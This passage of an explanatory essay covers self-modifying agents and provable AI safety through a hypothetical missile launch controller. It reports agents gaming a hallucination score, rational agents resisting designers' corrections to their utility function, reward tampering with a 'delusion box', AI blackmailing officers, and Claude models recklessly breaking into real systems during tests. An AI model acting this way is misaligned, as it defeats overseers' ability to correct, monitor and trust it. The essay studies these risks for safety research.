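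None of this proves anything about the next version, and unlike the Statistical Gödel Machine, the system has no bound on the chance of adopting a harmful change. The quantity it selects for stays the same because the agents can't edit the benchmark or the process that manages the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems such as Hyperagents also let the agent edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

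A fixed score doesn't ensure that agents achieve what their designers wanted. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to stop a language model from inventing the results of tools it hadn't run. They put special markers in the record of every real tool call, and lowered an agent's score if the model copied those markers into its own text. An agent could therefore raise its score by interfering with the markers, without inventing fewer results. They report that agents sometimes gamed the measure, more often when they could read the code that calculated it.

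### A gate that accepts all improvements and nothing else

Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can always halt and also recognise every improvement, including those that nobody has proved to be improvements. They use a simple score, which we can adapt to the launch controller. A program scores 1 if it answers the request "status" with "ready", and 0 if it gives any other answer or none.

Suppose the present controller answers "fault", so it scores 0. The proposed replacement, which we can call Contrary, follows these instructions:

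> On the request "status", run the gate on the present controller and on this program's own source code. If the gate accepts this program, answer "fault". If the gate rejects it, answer "ready".

The gate always halts, so it must either accept or reject Contrary. If it accepts, Contrary scores 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no improvement. If it rejects, Contrary scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

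Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem. Their result goes further by covering an easier task, in which a searcher reads the code that generates a list of proposals and only has to pick one improvement if the list contains any. The list that defeats the searcher begins with a program that outputs "fault" if the searcher picks it and "ready" otherwise, and every other entry is a copy of the present controller.

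Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help either. If a gate that flips coins gave the wrong verdict at most a third of the time, we could work through all its possible coin flips and take the majority verdict, which would give us the deterministic gate that the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret may stop somebody from writing Contrary, but Contrary exists whether or not anybody can find it. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person.

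The gate must accept every improvement and reject every other change. Either half is easy to meet alone, because the gate could avoid accepting non-improvements by rejecting everything, or avoid missing improvements by accepting everything. To prevent a launch, we needed only a gate that never accepts an unsafe program, and each mistaken rejection meant losing one upgrade. If the aim is to do as well as possible, missing an upgrade is also a failure.

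A gate that requires proofs, like the Gödel machine's, can avoid accepting changes that aren't improvements, but it misses infinitely many improvements. Suppose the present controller never answers the query "status" because its search for an answer never ends. A replacement that answers "ready" is better, but proving this requires proving that the search never ends. No sound formal system can prove that for every endless search.

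### Guarantees within a time limit

Moser and colleagues recover both halves of the guarantee by setting limits in advance. The gate evaluates a fixed number of proposals, allows a fixed time to generate each one, and counts an answer only if it arrives within a fixed number of steps, so it can run every proposal up to the limit and compare the scores.

The gate now correctly rejects Contrary. Contrary has to run the gate before it can answer, and the gate takes longer than the step limit because it runs each proposal for up to that many steps. Contrary therefore exceeds the limit and scores 0. The limit may differ from one update to the next, as long as the gate can calculate it beforehand.

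The same method works for expected reward in a simulated environment if the numbers of steps, actions and observations are finite, each action has a time limit, and all the probabilities and rewards are computable fractions. If they are arbitrary real numbers, it may be undecidable whether two scores are equal. In that case, a gate could accept only changes that raise the score by more than some known margin.

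These guarantees concern the score within the time limit, and that score can rise while the real one falls. Suppose the controller has to answer ten different requests, and each update makes one slow correct answer fast but replaces another with a wrong answer:

| Updates so far | Correct in time | Correct but too late | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
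| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because the score it measures rises from 0 to 5, while the total number of correct answers falls from 10 to 5. This happens without deception by any program. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

### When a program keeps its utility function by choice

A program that maximises a utility function may keep that function unchanged even without a gate. Because the launch controller maximises repair points, it would reject a change that made it save electricity instead, since it would then earn 2 repair points a day rather than 6. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to preserve its goals for this reason.

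*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the argument depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In the paper's model, each action also selects the agent's next utility function or its next policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. The paper compares three kinds of agent.

A *hedonistic* agent judges each future outcome by the utility function it will have at that time. It would switch from repairs to saving electricity, since 9 electricity points are more than 6 repair points. It would score even higher by switching to a function that gives every outcome the highest possible score.

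An *ignorant* agent judges outcomes by its current function but assumes that its current policy will keep making the decisions. It predicts 6 repair points a day whether it switches or not, so it may switch by accident.

A *realistic* agent also uses its present function, but it predicts what its successor will actually do. It compares 2 with 6 and refuses.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it type a command instead of a move and give itself a utility function that always returns 1. The hedonistic version types the command, but the realistic version doesn't, because the modified program would no longer try to win and would win fewer games.

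Everitt and colleagues' main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. If a successor would choose badly in a situation that might arise, adopting it lowers the agent's expected utility now, so an optimal agent doesn't adopt it. A successor may still behave badly in situations that the agent's own choices rule out. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. The theorem extends this result to agents that break ties in any way.

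Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described equivalent agents in 2011. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explain in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* that an agent in a later version of Orseau and Ring's framework sees its future versions as just another part of the environment, so it has to convince itself that they will behave well instead of taking this for granted.

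### When preservation fails or does harm

The theorem assumes that the agent predicts exactly how each action would change it. A controller that doesn't predict that a software update will replace its utility function has no reason to refuse the update.

It also assumes that the environment doesn't respond to the agent's code. Suppose a supplier will double the site's stock of spare parts if the controller changes its goal to saving electricity, and the extra parts will raise the daily repair score to 8 even with the heating off. A controller that optimises only the repair score would then make that change.

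In other cases, the agent preserves its utility function when its designers want it to change. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in the original function. If they intended the function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove a routine that makes it explore, because exploring usually reduces expected utility somewhat.

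An agent can also keep its utility function and tamper with the information that feeds it. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Suppose an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and expects an average of 0.5 if it has a box but doesn't use it. If *P* is the probability that it has a box, trying to use it gives an expected reward of at least *P*. Not trying gives at most *P* × 0.5 + (1 − *P*) × 1, where the final 1 is the highest reward possible in a world without a box. The agent will therefore try to use the box once *P* is above two-thirds, if not sooner. Ring and Orseau note that the Gödel machine's proofs wouldn't prevent this, since the agent is still maximising the same reward.

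They then let the environment change the agent's code. An agent that can give itself the maximum reward at every step can't gain any more, but it could lose all of that reward if the environment changed its code. In the special case they analyse, this agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact.

### Small mistakes that grow

Everitt's agent always chooses the best available action, which no real program can do. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent that may choose any action whose value is within a small error ε of the best. It receives between 0 and 1 points at each step and discounts future points by a factor γ for each step of delay. Its total value is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ). After *t* steps in which the agent could modify itself, the most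 it can have lost, up to a constant factor, is

> the smaller of ε/γ^(*t*−1) and 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the highest possible value is 10. The formula gives a loss of 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and the full 10 by step 67.

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. Suppose a modification would make the agent worthless starting 66 steps from now. The damage at that point is 10, but discounted to the present it is 10 × 0.9^66, or about 0.0095. This is within the permitted error of 0.01, so the agent may accept the modification.

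Other imperfections don't grow in this way. If the agent always chooses the best action according to a utility function that is wrong by up to 0.01 points a step, it keeps pursuing the same slightly mistaken goal, and the loss is never more than 0.2, however often it modifies itself. Errors in its beliefs or its discount factor also cause a bounded loss.

The growing loss is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will suffer it. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody can correct it. But their result means that proving each change is "almost optimal" isn't enough, even if the allowed error is tiny and the utility function never changes.

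### Trusting a successor with probabilities

A realistic agent has to know what its successor would do. If the successor is cleverer, the agent can't predict its decisions one by one, and if it requires a proof that they will all be good, it runs into the Löbian obstacle. Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would not interfere with its future decisions. This is tiling for utility maximisers, since the same design then repeats from one decision to the next.

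Probabilities help because the agent no longer needs a guarantee that its successor's conclusions are true. It only needs to expect the successor to decide at least as well as it could by fixing the decision now. Suppose new information sometimes makes shutting down the heating the better order, with the same 6 points for the right order and 2 for the wrong one. If the successor will choose correctly 99% of the time, its choice is worth 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 2 = 5.96 points. An order fixed today that would be right 90% of the time is worth 5.6, so the controller leaves the choice to its successor, although it can't prove that the successor will be right.

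Self-reference still causes difficulties, as in the sentence "the controller gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the controller does so and knows that it does, it should be certain that the sentence is true. If it doesn't, and knows that, it should be certain that the sentence is false. So a program can't have both perfectly coherent probabilities and exact knowledge of them. Demski and colleagues point to work by Paul Christiano and others that avoids such contradictions, but a real computer couldn't carry out the method.

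### Tiling results for updateless agents

Demski and colleagues prove their results for Dai's updateless decision theory. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent picks the table of inputs and outputs with the highest expected utility under its initial beliefs. Some outputs are self-modifications, which determine what the agent will do on later inputs.

Every table that contains self-modifications has a counterpart that contains none but produces the same outward behaviour. For instance, the controller could edit its code on Monday so that it will service the pumps on Friday, or it could use a table that already has "service the pumps" as Friday's output. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on outward behaviour. The two tables are then equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers the one with self-modifications.

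They don't find this result very satisfying, because a single calculation settles every decision in advance, so the agent never has to trust a later calculation. Also, no realistic agent could work out its response to every possible input beforehand.

UDT 1.0 chooses an output only when an input arrives, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a green or red button twice, and its memory is erased in between, so it doesn't know what it pressed the first time. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth an expected $4 and pressing green only $2. It may then settle for $5, and it would gain from a self-modification that forced it to press green both times. A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such situations.

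The most informative theorem uses five assumptions:

1. A self-modification fixes the response to one other input, and that response isn't itself a self-modification.
2. Making the modification is worth exactly as much as only appearing to make it and then giving the same response anyway.
3. The agent knows the rule by which it makes decisions, though not which decisions the rule will produce.
4. The agent is certain that the later response that looks best on its own is also the one that fits best with its present action.
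5. The agent expects the later response that belongs to the best combination to be worth at least as much as any specific response it could name now.

Suppose that on Monday the controller considers an edit that would force it to service the pumps on Friday. By the second assumption, the edit is worth no more than leaving the code alone and servicing the pumps on Friday. That plan is worth no more than the best combination of a Monday action and a Friday action. By the last two assumptions, the controller expects to do at least as well as that best combination if it takes a suitable action on Monday and uses its usual rule to choose Friday's action. By the third assumption, it knows that it will follow that rule. Some Monday action without the edit is therefore at least as good as the edit.

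This argument respects the Vingean principle because the controller never predicts what it will do on Friday. But the fifth assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. A program with limited computing time may not know this in advance, and they only conjecture that a theory of probability for unfinished calculations could replace the assumption with a realistic one.

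The first assumption excludes most of the changes a self-improving program would make, such as replacing its whole method of choosing orders. Demski and colleagues expect that future theorems can relax it considerably, but not remove it for agents that learn from experience. A permanent change goes on having effects forever, so the agent can never finish observing whether the change was good.

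## Does a proof about code guarantee anything about missiles in the world?

A proof about the launch controller's code supports a conclusion about missiles only if we add assumptions about the hardware, the missile site and the people who work there. We can find out whether those assumptions are true only by observation, because a proof just shows what follows from them. Researchers disagree about how much of the world we can describe accurately enough to use in a proof.

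### Three statements about a launch

Engineers could try to prove any of these statements:

| Name | Statement | A way to violate it | What a proof must describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | This program never sends the launch signal. | The controller puts the signal on its wire. | The program and its hardware |
| No cause | Nothing this program does leads to a launch. | An officer launches after reading a false report from the controller. | Also the missile site, and every person and machine that reacts to the controller |
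| No launch | No launch occurs. | Lightning ignites the engine. | Also everything else that could set off the missile |

The statements in the table get stronger from top to bottom. If no launch ever occurs, the program can't have led to one. If nothing the program does leads to a launch, and the wire works, then the program never sends the signal.

The proof about the read-only gate establishes "no signal". Its invariant refers only to the gate's code and the wire, so it holds regardless of who is in the silo or what they believe. Only one of the proof's five assumptions, that no other message sets off the missile, is about the missile itself.

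To prove "no cause", we first have to define what it means for an action to lead to a launch. We could say the program caused a launch if the launch would not have happened had the program done nothing. But if two controllers send the launch signal at the same moment, this test counts neither as a cause, because the launch would have happened without either one. The test also counts too many actions as causes. An accurate temperature report might delay a technician by a minute and, through a long series of accidents, contribute to a launch years later. A program that had to avoid every such effect could never send anything.

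A proof about the controller's code alone can't guarantee "no launch", since somebody could switch the controller off and launch by hand. The engineers would have to prove something about the missile instead. This can be easy, because a missile without fuel can't launch no matter what any program does. But giving the controller "no launch" as a goal would be a mistake, because a program trying to prevent every launch has a reason to interfere with any officer or computer that might order one.

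### A program that builds another program elsewhere

Suppose the launch controller has a read-only gate and answers a request for a report with the text of a working program. A maintenance computer wired to a second missile runs the text, and that missile launches. The controller never sent the launch signal, so the theorem about it is still true.

Our definition of a safe program doesn't cover this case either, because it follows chains of accepted replacements, and here the controller accepted none and kept its own wire. We could extend the definition to every program the controller writes, but whether a text is a program depends on the machine that reads it. A series of ordinary database queries might trigger an undiscovered bug in a particular server and give the sender control of it. A proof that rules this out would need the code of every machine the output might reach, including the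 bugs.

Restricting the outputs helps, but even restricted outputs can carry a program. Suppose the gate lets through only whole-number temperatures from −40 to 60. Each report is then one of 101 possible messages and carries about 6.7 bits, so 150 reports can carry about 1,000 bits, which is enough for a short program. The program is harmless unless some machine decodes the temperatures and runs the result. The safety argument therefore has to assume that no machine at the site does this, which is reasonable.

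### Hardware that runs only proved programs

The engineers could also prevent the second launch by making the maintenance computer block the program. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes this kind of protection for all dangerous machines. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems tend to preserve their goals.

In their plan, a processor runs a program only if the program comes with a proof that it meets the processor's specification. Other devices have a "provable contract", which is secure hardware that checks a formal condition before the device acts. A missile's contract might require certain cryptographic signatures. A "meta-contract" controls changes to other contracts, perhaps by requiring a vote, so people can update the rules without leaving the device unprotected.

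Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, followed by the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. Military personnel now carry out the rules for a nuclear launch, and an AI might persuade, bribe or blackmail them. Tegmark and Omohundro don't want an AI to control launches either, so they would build the launch conditions into hardware. The hardware would delete its secret keys if its sensors detected tampering. They acknowledge that attackers could exploit such defences to disable a device.

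The plan doesn't depend on any one machine. Somebody who wants to release an engineered virus may need design software, a data centre, a DNA synthesiser and a drone. If each of these requires a proof of safety, the attacker has to get past all of them.

The central argument for provably safe AI is that even a superintelligent program can't do something that is provably impossible. This holds where the proof's assumptions describe the world correctly, but a program could still find a physical effect that the assumptions leave out.

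Tegmark and Omohundro also use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that proof is probably the only way to avoid an existential catastrophe. Under this theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems, a sentence has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every mathematical structure that fits the axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

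If a fully described computer with finite memory is safe, a proof of its safety exists, because a list of all its reachable states would be one. A missile site may be safe without such a proof. Suppose the axioms describing the site leave open whether the night officer takes bribes. Then they allow for a corrupt officer who launches the missile, so no proof of safety exists, even if the real officer is honest. A missing proof can therefore mean that the description is incomplete, not that the site is unsafe. Finding the gap is still useful, because an attacker would look for it too.

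### Adding a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general framework for proofs about what happens after a program produces an output. It has three parts:

- A world model predicts how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

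For the launch controller, the world model would describe what officers and machines do after each report. The specification might limit how much the controller raises the yearly probability of a launch, compared with a controller that does nothing. The verifier would try to prove that the controller stays within that limit. It could also check each output separately, and then nobody would need to understand how the AI chose it.

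Dalrymple and colleagues note that theoretical definitions of causation and harm exist, though neither is easy to formalise in general. A proxy for harm may also stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for the proxy. The missile example avoids part of this difficulty because "launch" is much clearer than "harm".

They rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully checked rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. "No signal" comes close to this level, since it depends on the controller's hardware but not on what the wire connects to.

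Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by listing a set of possible behaviours and proving the specification for all of them, so the model doesn't have to predict exactly what people will do. For example, an officer might file each report, ignore it or call a technician, and the proof would cover every sequence of these choices. But if the list includes "launch after reading an alarming report", the proof fails for any controller that can send an alarming report. If the engineers leave this behaviour out, they are assuming that no officer would do it.

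The framework can also allow for mistakes in the world model. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far. If the controller provably meets the specification according to the model, then over *n* steps it meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

> (1 − ε)^*n*

At one step per second, a year has about 31.5 million steps. If ε is one in a billion, the guarantee for the year is about 96.9%. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee drops to about 2 in 100 trillion, which is useless. The proof doesn't establish the value of ε, so engineers have to estimate it from observations. Rare failures and changing conditions make that difficult, as they do for statistical tests of a successor.

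To limit these errors, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring whether the world still matches the model and switching to a trusted backup if it doesn't. They also suggest approving a system only for limited periods. Both measures suit the launch controller, which can safely stop at any moment. A self-driving car can't switch off in traffic, so its backup must be able to bring it to a safe stop.

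Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee, as a larger ε does here. The second is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Both points seem right. Their third reply is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model with sufficient accuracy. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might try.

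### What had these programmes delivered by 2026?

The largest attempt to put this framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It has £59 million of funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do useful work in areas like energy grids and clinical trials under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

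ARIA later cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. By then, his leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

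Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million for specialised AI went to building verification tools instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would begin with cybersecurity and move on to physical systems as the tools improved. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, though existing projects continued. The team on one of these projects had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

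Ammann describes tools under development but reports no finished system with a proof about its effects in the world. According to a later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, by December 2026 the agency was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team would then attack the software. The agency had not yet announced who would receive funding from its earlier cybersecurity call.

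Tegmark's work has also concentrated on code. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports tests in which people wrote a specification and an AI had to write both the program and the proof. The AI succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. When the AI only had to prove an existing program correct, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. Tegmark's team was also verifying the Signal messaging app. In 2026, Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal's library and Claude's proofs about 123 other libraries showed that AI could do such work on a large scale.

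These results are important, but they are about what programs do inside a computer, so they belong with "no signal" in the table. None of them covers how an officer responds to a message.

Proofs about code can still make real machines safer. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, in which verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. This is good evidence that verified code removes weaknesses that attackers would otherwise use, but it doesn't show that the helicopter can't crash.

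### Can engineers prove things about physical objects?

Sceptics point out that the proofs now in use cover much less than the whole machine. NASA engineers formally checked software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The checks could rule out certain bugs, but they couldn't guarantee that the parachute would open or that no transistor would fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, many for reasons unrelated to software.

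However, some proofs about physical behaviour are quite simple. Suppose a metal arm on a spring closes the launch circuit if it moves 12 centimetres from its resting point. The engineers pull it out 10 centimetres and let go. If *m* is the arm's mass, *k* the stiffness of the spring, *x* the arm's position and *v* its speed, the total energy is

> ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

The spring pulls the arm back with a force of *kx*, so energy passes between the spring and the arm's motion without changing the total. At the start, the spring is stretched by 10 centimetres and holds all the energy. Stretching it to 12 centimetres would take more energy than this, and friction can only reduce the total, so the arm never closes the circuit.

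This is an invariant, like the evenness of the counter, so it holds at all future times. We can therefore prove something about a physical system without simulating it or predicting its behaviour in detail. But the proof assumes that nothing outside the system adds energy. An earthquake might add the extra 44% that the arm needs to reach 12 centimetres.

Such an invariant is harder to find for people. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a minimal set of genes. In 2024, a team from Google and Harvard published a detailed map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes. A physical simulation would need a far larger model and far more measurements to predict an officer's reaction to a report.

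Better physics wouldn't supply those measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even with a perfect theory of physics, we couldn't determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans without also knowing the state of human cells. An engineer has to observe those initial conditions and allow for whatever remains unknown.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This is probably a smaller problem for a missile site, because a new theory would still have to match the results of existing experiments, including those on ordinary electronics. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest also proving that a system stays within the conditions where current theories are accurate. The main difficulty is using those theories to describe a particular machine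 correctly.

An attack called Rowhammer shows how this can go wrong. Computer memory commonly stores each bit as a small electric charge. Accessing the same rows of memory many times in quick succession can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and change their bits. If the launch controller's gate is in this kind of memory, the body might be able to alter the gate without executing an instruction that writes to it. The proof that the body can't write to the gate would still be valid, but it would rest on the false assumption that bits change only when an instruction writes to them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

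Engineers could add Rowhammer to the model and prove that no sequence of memory accesses changes the gate, or they could move the gate to a read-only chip. Either would stop this attack, but the new proof would still depend on a description of how the hardware behaves.

The machine in the silo may also differ from the one in the proof if, for example, somebody has installed a different chip or added a second wire. Ammann includes this among the programme's open problems, because a regulator who accepts a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the actual system. Cryptographic keys and tamper sensors can help, but somebody has to inspect the equipment or trust whoever made it.

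### How strong do the models have to be?

Supporters of formal verification reply that engineers don't simulate every atom to build bridges that stand for centuries. They use equations, tables of material properties and design rules, and they know when these apply. An AI could design a bridge and prove that the design follows all the rules, so nobody would have to trust the AI.

People wrote those rules for engineers who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wants it to collapse can look for a case that the rules allow but nobody considered. An AI that searches through millions of designs might find one, and the bridge would fall even though the proof was correct. The same applies to a missile site if the program choosing the reports is looking for one that leads to a launch. A world model that is accurate enough for ordinary use may therefore not be accurate enough against a capable adversary.

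Supporters of verification think such adversaries make proof more necessary, because testing can miss the one input that an attacker will use. Both sides have a point, since a proof rules out all the weaknesses inside the model, but attackers can still exploit the differences between the model and the world.

The two sides come closest to agreeing on narrow specifications. Nobody can yet prove that a DNA synthesiser will never make anything harmful, because that would require predicting what each sequence does in a human body. It is much easier to prove that the synthesiser makes only sequences with a valid digital signature from a safety authority. This replaces a claim that the machine will never cause harm with one more like a claim that it will never send a certain signal, which engineers know how to prove. People at the authority still have to decide which sequences are safe, and they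 may make mistakes.

Engineers avoided the limits of Rice's theorem by choosing programs that are easy to analyse. They can make much of a missile site easy to analyse too, for instance by using simple switches and removing unnecessary connections, but they can't do this with the weather or an officer's brain.

### When the program is a trained neural network

Even "no signal" is harder to prove if the launch controller is a neural network connected directly to the wire. Nobody wrote rules for the network, and training set its numbers automatically, so verification tools have to work out which outputs it can produce with those numbers.

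Consider a tiny network that receives a number *x* between 0 and 1. It has two units, which calculate

> max(0, 2*x* − 1) and max(0, 1 − 2*x*)

The network adds the two results and launches if the total is above 1.5. It never launches, because the first unit gives 0 when *x* is at most 0.5 and the second gives 0 when *x* is at least 0.5, so the total is never above 1. A quick check based only on each unit's range of 0 to 1 gives a false alarm, because those ranges allow a total as high as 2.

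To remove the false alarm, we had to split the problem into cases according to whether each unit is zero. A network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 combinations of zero and non-zero units, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verification tools avoid checking most of them individually by calculating bounds for many combinations at once, and split the problem further only where the bounds are too loose.

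One standard test for these tools is a set of 45 networks, each with 300 units, that advise drones how to avoid other aircraft. A typical property is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Since 2022, an annual competition for verification tools has also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The properties to be proved for this classifier are much narrower. They state that its answer for one photograph stays the same if a few pixels change, or if all of them change very slightly.

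A network's size is therefore a poor indicator of how much anyone has proved about it. Scrivens's experiments showed the same trade-off, with a far smaller provably safe region for the larger network. In May 2026, Ammann wrote that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable.

Ammann considers neural certificates a promising alternative. A certificate is a function whose existence implies the property, as the energy of the spring implied that the arm would never reach 12 centimetres. Nobody knows a simple energy formula for a power grid controlled by a neural network, but a second network can learn a function that plays the same role. A checker then has to confirm that the function behaves as required everywhere in the model, which, as with proofs, is much easier than finding the function.

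A certificate still needs a specification. We can state precisely that a small change to a photograph shouldn't change the answer, but we have no formal definition of all the photographs that show a missile. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead of each part. For example, engineers can define a collision for a self-driving car without defining what a pedestrian looks like to its camera. The proof then has to allow for the camera's mistakes, or include an assumption about how often they occur.

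Tegmark would avoid most of these problems by not deploying powerful neural networks. He would use them to discover methods, then have AI rewrite those methods as ordinary, verified code. His earlier talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, describes a small example. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers. An automatic tool analyzed the network and produced a Python program that did the same job. They proved in Dafny that the method adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

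Addition has a short, exact specification, unlike most abilities of a large language model. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. In 2023, he and Omohundro worried that a network might need human-level general intelligence to do this itself, which some researchers think would be too late. They hoped that a separate AI could extract the knowledge earlier.

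Proving "no signal" for the launch controller requires none of this if the network is in the body and its outputs pass through the read-only gate. But "no cause" would still depend on what the network writes in its reports.

### Tests that were not simulations

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online.

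Suppose somebody had assumed beforehand that the test network had no outside connection, and had proved from this that the models couldn't affect any outside system. A proof checker would have accepted the proof, but the conclusion would have been false because the premise was false. Inspecting the network would have revealed the mistake, which rechecking the proof could not do.

The false premise only partly explains what happened. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models had also tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly. The proposal to stop a system when the world no longer matches its model could fail in a similar way if the system itself has to notice the mismatch, because it may explain the evidence away. Engineers therefore have a good reason to have something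 else check for the mismatch.

Engineers could make the same mistake with the launch controller by testing a new body on a wire they wrongly believe is disconnected. Any proof of "no cause" that relied on the disconnection would then not protect them. The read-only gate would still block the launch signal, because its proof doesn't depend on where the wire leads.
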